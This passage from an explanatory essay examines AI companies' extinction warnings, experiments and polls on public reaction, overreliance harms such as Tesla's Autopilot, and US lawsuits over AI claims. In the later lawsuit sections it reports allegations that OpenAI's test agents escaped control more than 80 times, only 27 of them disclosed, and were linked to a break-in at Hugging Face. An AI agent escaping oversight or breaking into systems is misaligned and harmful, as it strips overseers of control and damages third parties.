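Their reply about companies focusing discussion on the future is weaker. They mention that OpenAI allegedly used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, and infer that the company wanted less discussion of any kind of harm. But a company might want to control who gives the warnings, publicizing its own while silencing its staff.

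Governor Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians can deal with current harms while others talk about extinction, but not how much more politicians would have done without that talk.

The second premise assumes that attention is limited, so more attention to one danger means less for others. Swoboda and colleagues reply that worry about one risk can make people more interested in others. They concede that some trade-offs may exist. For example, removing biased material from training data would help with discrimination but might do nothing to prevent extinction, so a developer or regulator with a small budget might have to choose. Their co-author Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published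 the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but readers can check these objections for themselves.

### Experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on individual readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

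If the distraction claim were true of these readers, the headlines about existential risk should have made them less concerned about immediate harms. The table gives the effects of those headlines. The last column is the p-value, the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of them would probably pass that test by chance even if headlines had no effect, so the p-values include an adjustment for the number of hypotheses.

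| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
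| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of these results suggests that warnings about existential risk distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and disappeared in the larger third experiment. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

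This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But the participants could give every danger a high rating, while newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time for hearings. The experiments can't show how editors, legislators or research funders divide their time and money, or how years of such headlines affect people.

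Critics can therefore accept the results and still say that the distraction happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential AI governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The review concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against a simple version of the distraction claim about individuals but leave open the effects on funding and regulation.

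There is a little evidence about institutions. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found that Google searches related to AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that organizations working on it still had funding. A critic could answer that both would have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Testing this would require comparing the number of hearings, news stories and grants devoted to current harms before and after a burst of warnings like the one in September 2026.

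### How the public responds

Many Americans were worried about extinction long before Coxon resigned. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in October 2025, 53 percent of 1,770 American adults told the pollster YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

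About a week after Hubinger's post, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents in a new poll saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The difference from 53 percent does not measure the effect of the warnings, because the questions were different and people had also spent the summer hearing about AI agents breaking into companies.

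The public's concern doesn't seem to be helping the companies. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* adds that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, and are optimistic about its potential for science. A company trying to grow quickly wouldn't want most of the public to favor a slowdown, but public opinion may have done the industry little harm so far. Hendrix notes that the Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown.

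Warnings might also affect how much people trust AI companies. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analyzed a nationally representative US survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions on AI. Warnings might therefore weaken support for regulation if they make a company seem honest, or strengthen it if they make the company seem reckless. But Bullock and colleagues didn't test whether warnings change trust. Trust also might not cause the difference in support, since people who like AI may trust the companies and oppose restrictions for that reason.

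Kestin and Soares studied a longer and more detailed warning. On March 11, 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 filled in the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

The average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged. Newcomers were the easiest to persuade. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

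People who choose to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical, and their starting estimate was ten times the median in Grace's survey. They also answered a slightly different question, which included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares. Without a comparison group who heard someone else, such as a skeptic, we can't tell how much of the change came from his arguments and how much from spending an hour thinking about extinction.

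Kestin and Soares calculate a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 by comparing the observed split, 29 increases in worry to six decreases, with what one would expect if people were equally likely to move either way. This is strong evidence that the audience became more worried, but it has no bearing on whether they were right to.

### Whether warnings sell AI

The sales-pitch argument works only if warnings make AI seem more capable and this impression makes people buy it or invest in it. Hoes and Gilardi's results give some support to the first part. Their headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

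But customers pay for a different capability. Reading the headlines could make someone more convinced that AI might kill people without making them more convinced that it can write good code. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also suspected that people's ratings of AI's "capability" partly reflected how likely and how severe they thought the harm was.

Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Kestin and Soares measured whether anyone became more willing to pay for AI or to buy shares in a company that makes it. Swoboda and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that talk of existential risk had increased investment. In the October 2025 YouGov poll, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so fear of AI evidently doesn't put everyone off, but this doesn't show that fear attracts customers.

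The claim that warnings sell AI is therefore plausible but unproven, and so is the defenders' claim that warnings drive business away. Researchers could test both by showing investors the same product announcement with and without a warning about extinction, and asking what they would pay for the company's shares. They would need to test customers separately, because a warning that impresses investors might alarm customers.

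## How overstated claims make products dangerous, and when courts ask about intent

Claims that persuade people to buy an AI system can also change how they use it. People who think a system is more capable than it is may stop checking its work and miss its mistakes. This overreliance can make a false capability claim dangerous even if the company believed it.

Some false capability claims are lies and others are honest mistakes. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, mentions that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on an image-recognition test, but also describes errors such as testing a system on data unlike the data it will be used on. A program that detects tumors in one hospital's scans may do much worse on another's. If doctors at the second hospital trust the accuracy figure from the first and stop checking the program's results, they will miss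 the same tumors whether the developer invented the figure or measured it carefully on the first hospital's scans.

### Why a weak system can be more dangerous

Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers use two driver-assistance systems for a million miles each. The weak one makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the strong one every 100,000. Attentive drivers fail to correct one mistake in 1,000, while drivers who think the car can drive itself fail to correct one in 100.

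| System | Dangerous mistakes | Expected crashes, attentive drivers | Expected crashes, overconfident drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Strong | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Telling drivers that the car can drive itself adds nine crashes if the system is weak and about a tenth of a crash if it is strong, whether or not the manufacturer believes the claim. So a critic who shows that an AI product is much worse than advertised may have found a danger rather than a reason to worry less.

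Overstated claims make a product more dangerous only up to a point, because drivers would soon learn to watch a system that failed every mile. The most hazardous system is probably one that works long enough for people to stop paying attention but still fails more often than they expect.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Thais calls self-driving cars perhaps the most over-hyped use of AI. In 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described self-driving as almost a solved problem. That year Tesla began offering Autopilot, which can steer and control the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Tesla later sold a more ambitious package as Full Self-Driving, which also needs a driver's supervision. In a 2016 promotional video, Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

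The name of a driver-assistance system affects what people think it can do. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five of these systems, telling them each system's name but not the make of car. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33 percent for any other name. The survey measured only what people inferred from the names, and owners might learn better by driving the car.

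In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation of Autopilot and described a similar problem, a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part.

One fatal crash led to a trial in 2025. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake if something was in front of it.

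Tesla blamed McGee, who was pressing the accelerator and overriding the car's speed control. It said no car at the time could have prevented the crash. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict.

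The judge had dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial, so the jury decided whether Autopilot had a defective design and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings. The jurors heard a lot about Tesla's marketing but did not have to say how much it contributed to the crash. The verdict is therefore better evidence that the law can hold a company responsible for overreliance than that the name "Autopilot" caused this death.

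In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Tesla had pointed to its warnings that drivers must stay attentive, but the judge thought a reasonable customer would still believe that a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" didn't need constant attention. The department threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars in the state, then dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there. Tesla went to court to overturn the finding.

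The California law covers statements that a company knew, or with reasonable care should have known, were misleading. Musk may well have believed that full self-driving was close, but that belief would not have helped Benavides Leon, and it isn't a complete defense under this law. A manufacturer that believes its own claims may even be more dangerous in one respect, because it has less reason to add alarms for inattentive drivers if it thinks the alarms will soon be unnecessary.

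### When a company's belief matters in court

American law has several ways of holding a company responsible, and they treat belief differently. The details vary from state to state.

| Legal claim | What the person suing has to prove | Whether the company's belief matters |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | A defect in the product caused harm | No |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew or could have known about | Honestly overlooking the danger may not be an excuse |
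| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable one would have, given what it knew or should have known | An unreasonable belief is no defense |
| Deceptive advertising | The claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important | Usually not |
| Fraud | The company made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, and someone relied on it and lost by it | Yes |
| Punitive damages | The company acted with malice or consciously disregarded other people's safety | Yes |

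Under strict liability, overstated claims can help make a product defective. By one common test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, and the Florida Supreme Court noted in 2015 that manufacturers help create those expectations. A car that would otherwise pass this test could therefore fail it because its name exaggerates what the car can do.

The law is less settled on whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, under product liability law after her son's suicide. The judge allowed these claims only over defects in the app itself, not over the ideas the chatbot expressed. The defendants settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

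Fraud is different because sincerity can be a complete defense. In *Derry v Peek*, an English case from 1889 that influenced American law, the directors of a tram company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. They believed this, but the company still needed official permission and didn't get it. The House of Lords held that a false statement is not fraud if the speaker honestly believes it, even if they were careless in believing it, but that it is fraud if the speaker doesn't care whether it is true. An executive who makes up a figure because it sounds good, which Frankfurt would call bullshit, could therefore commit fraud without believing the figure is wrong.

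Opinions are another exception. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that investors could not sue over a sincere opinion in a share-offering document just because it turned out to be wrong. They could sue if the company didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out facts that made the opinion misleading. Under this rule, a lawsuit over a prediction of AGI in two years may depend on whether the chief executive really expected it.

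Punitive damages are meant to punish, so courts ask about the company's state of mind. The judge in the Tesla case let the jury consider them because the evidence could support a finding that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life. They added $200 million to the verdict. The jury could have awarded compensation without considering Tesla's state of mind.

### Puffery and failure to warn

A seller may lawfully make vague boasts that no sensible customer would rely on, such as "the best coffee in the world", even if the seller doesn't believe them. Lawyers call such boasts puffery.

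The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which began the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in June, quotes claims that range from specific to vague. OpenAI said its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks, which someone could test. Altman described GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which is harder to classify as either. A company that announced it had achieved AGI could argue that the term is too vague to mislead anyone, so the lack of an agreed definition makes a capability claim harder to punish as well as to check.

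Florida contrasts these boasts with research by public broadcasters that it says found errors in about 45 percent of chatbots' answers about world events. It also says that OpenAI's advertisements didn't mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. If so, the advertisements encouraged the kind of trust that leads to overreliance, though the state would still have to connect that trust to particular harms.

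Saying publicly that AI is dangerous does not necessarily protect a company from a claim that it failed to warn. A useful warning describes the hazard people face and how to avoid it. A parent who hears Altman say that AI might end the world does not learn whether a chatbot could encourage a teenager's self-harm, one of the dangers that Florida says OpenAI never disclosed.

### Actions against false claims about AI

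Two federal agencies have acted against companies that overstated what their AI could do. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers. Most of the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

| Company and agency | What it claimed | What the agency said | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, SEC, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not built this capability | $225,000 penalty |
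| Global Predictions, SEC, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, SEC, 2025 | Its drive-through system removed the need for people to take orders | Most orders needed human help | No fine |
| DoNotPay, FTC, 2024 | It sold a "robot lawyer" | It had not tested whether the service matched a human lawyer | $193,000 payment |
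| Evolv, FTC, 2024 | Its scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects | The scanners missed some weapons | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| Workado, FTC, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98 percent accurate | Accuracy was 53 percent on general text | No fine, but it must have evidence for future claims |

Evolv's scanners are the clearest example of physical danger. According to the FTC, they failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student brought to school and used to stab another student. A school that installs a scanner may reduce other checks, so a false claim about the scanner could leave students less safe than before.

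The agencies did not have to prove that anyone lied in most of these cases. The FTC asks whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable people, and the SEC used a rule against Delphia that requires only negligence. But a sincere belief that his software worked would be a defense for Albert Saniger, whom federal prosecutors charged with fraud in April 2025. They allege that he raised more than $42 million for Nate, a shopping app, by claiming that AI completed purchases automatically, when the true automation rate was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines did the job by hand.

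These sums are tiny compared with the money AI companies raise, so they probably do little to deter a large developer. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agencies. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, saying the order unduly burdened AI innovation. But that order was about supplying the tool, and the FTC has kept pursuing companies that make false claims. In autumn 2026 it also began investigating the largest developers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to reports that the FTC had confirmed an investigation of AI companies over risks to consumers and demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

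### Suits over OpenAI's reassurances

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse the company of making ChatGPT overly agreeable so that users would trust it, and of misleading consumers about its safety. They say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others.

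These states object mainly to what OpenAI said to reassure people, so their case gains little if its leaders' warnings about extinction were sincere. They have to show that OpenAI's statements or omissions about safety were likely to mislead consumers. To win damages, they will generally also have to connect the deception to actual harm, which may be difficult because a person in crisis may have acted for many reasons. The states want penalties and changes to ChatGPT, and some want the courts to restrict self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values. A court could easily accept that OpenAI misled parents and still refuse to restrict self-improving AI, because that request concerns a different danger.

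OpenAI responded that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The cases are at an early stage.

Florida's earlier lawsuit uses both reassurances and warnings. The state accuses OpenAI of fraud for saying that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and sues Altman personally. In one of its strict liability claims, it alleges that OpenAI and Altman knew of ChatGPT's potential to cause harm, "including—according to them—the extinction of humanity", and that such dangers outweigh any benefits. The warnings are weak support for this claim because Altman has mostly talked about extinction in connection with much more powerful systems, and a court weighing a product's risks and benefits has to consider the product that people used.

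Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. Showing that OpenAI should have known would be enough for negligence, but normally not for fraud. The state's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation, and it counts a company as acting willfully even if it only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

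In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, argued that the company could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). The judge had not ruled by mid-November. OpenAI has been trying to keep the case away from a state jury (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*).

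### Suits that use developers' warnings

California makes better use of a developer's warnings in its November 16 lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks "for nearly a decade". It concludes that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" once OpenAI decided to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

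California treats the attack as an ordinary failure of supervision and dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, so it doesn't need to show that superintelligence is coming. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

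The state has two main claims. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, it can win by proving that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful or unfair, or that its assurances about safeguards were likely to deceive the public, without proving that anyone meant to deceive. It also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, which means a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. Knowledge can matter for this second claim. When California cities and counties sued lead paint makers, an appeals court in 2017 required proof that the companies actually knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint for home interiors. The OpenAI case concerns the company's testing rather than its advertising, but years of warnings would help the state if a court required similar proof.

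California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits, and fine each defendant $2,500 for each violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's claim that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Even if they all have the problem, they could all have been careless. OpenAI also pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards, which are more relevant to whether a court still needs to order changes. The case had just begun in November.

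The four nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12 are trying to prove much more. They want a court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny, the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include developing AGI at all, letting AI systems improve themselves, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

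The nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property, which California requires of private groups that sue under this law. According to Swenson, they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case has some chance. They must then prove that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair, and that a ban on development is a suitable remedy. Meta declined to comment when the nonprofits sued, and the other companies did not immediately respond. By the following day, no court had ruled and none of the companies had filed an answer.

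Courts usually let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements against it, but the defendant can dispute what they mean. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world but omit the words "sort of", which appear in Gizmodo's version. Altman added that there would be great companies in the meantime. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the remark was a joke made before the company existed. A Google DeepMind paper that the plaintiffs also cite is better evidence of what a company knew. It says AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity".

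The companies could say that their leaders exaggerated. That might weaken the claim that the companies knew of a grave danger, but it would invite the accusation that they misled the public. A safer defense would be that the warnings were sincere and the companies took reasonable precautions. Plaintiffs would then have to examine whether the precautions were reasonable, which is a more useful question for a court than what Altman believes.

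### A suit over support for a slowdown

Companies can also face lawsuits for taking the danger seriously. In September 2026, paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, which could leave subscribers with worse products than competition would have given them (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

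The subscribers have to prove that the companies made an agreement and that it unreasonably restricted competition. Similar public statements are not enough, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that even similar conduct does not support such a claim unless something suggests an actual agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a limited exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. The request suggests that he thought an agreement might be illegal, but also that he hadn't yet made one. Altman had said that work on safety did not need to wait for an exemption. The case is at an early stage.

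If the companies made such an agreement, their belief that it would save lives might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this justification without needing to decide whether the engineers were sincere, because the law assumes that competition is good for the public. Developers who want a joint slowdown therefore have a good reason to ask the government to require one.

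### Why a warning can show foreseeability without showing likelihood

In negligence law, harm is foreseeable if a careful company would have considered it when deciding what precautions to take, even if the harm was unlikely. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI agents will escape from a test and do $50 million of damage. The expected loss is $50,000, so under his formula a company should pay $20,000 for better isolation that would prevent the escape.

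A company's earlier warning can show that the company had thought of the danger, which makes it harder to claim that nobody could have seen the accident coming. But the warning may have been a guess, so plaintiffs need other evidence of how probable the harm was. The warning also has to concern roughly the same kind of harm that occurred. OpenAI's statements about AI-powered cyberattacks match what happened to Hugging Face, but a forecast of human extinction doesn't show that a company foresaw bad medical advice.

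Likelihood matters more when nobody has suffered the harm yet. Courts are usually reluctant to ban an activity because of a future nuisance unless the harm is highly probable or close at hand. The nonprofits can point to break-ins that have already happened, but these may justify better security without justifying an end to AI development. To get development stopped, they will probably need evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, and Amodei's 25 percent estimate is only one person's opinion.

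If lawyers can quote every admission of danger in court, a cautious company may tell its staff to stop making them. The public would lose little if this removed only a few unsupported percentages, but losing reports of failed tests and escaped agents would be much worse because outsiders often have no other way to learn about them. The duty to warn customers about dangerous products only partly solves this problem, since it may not cover systems that a company uses internally and never sells. Legislators could require companies to report serious incidents, so that keeping quiet would no longer be the safer choice.
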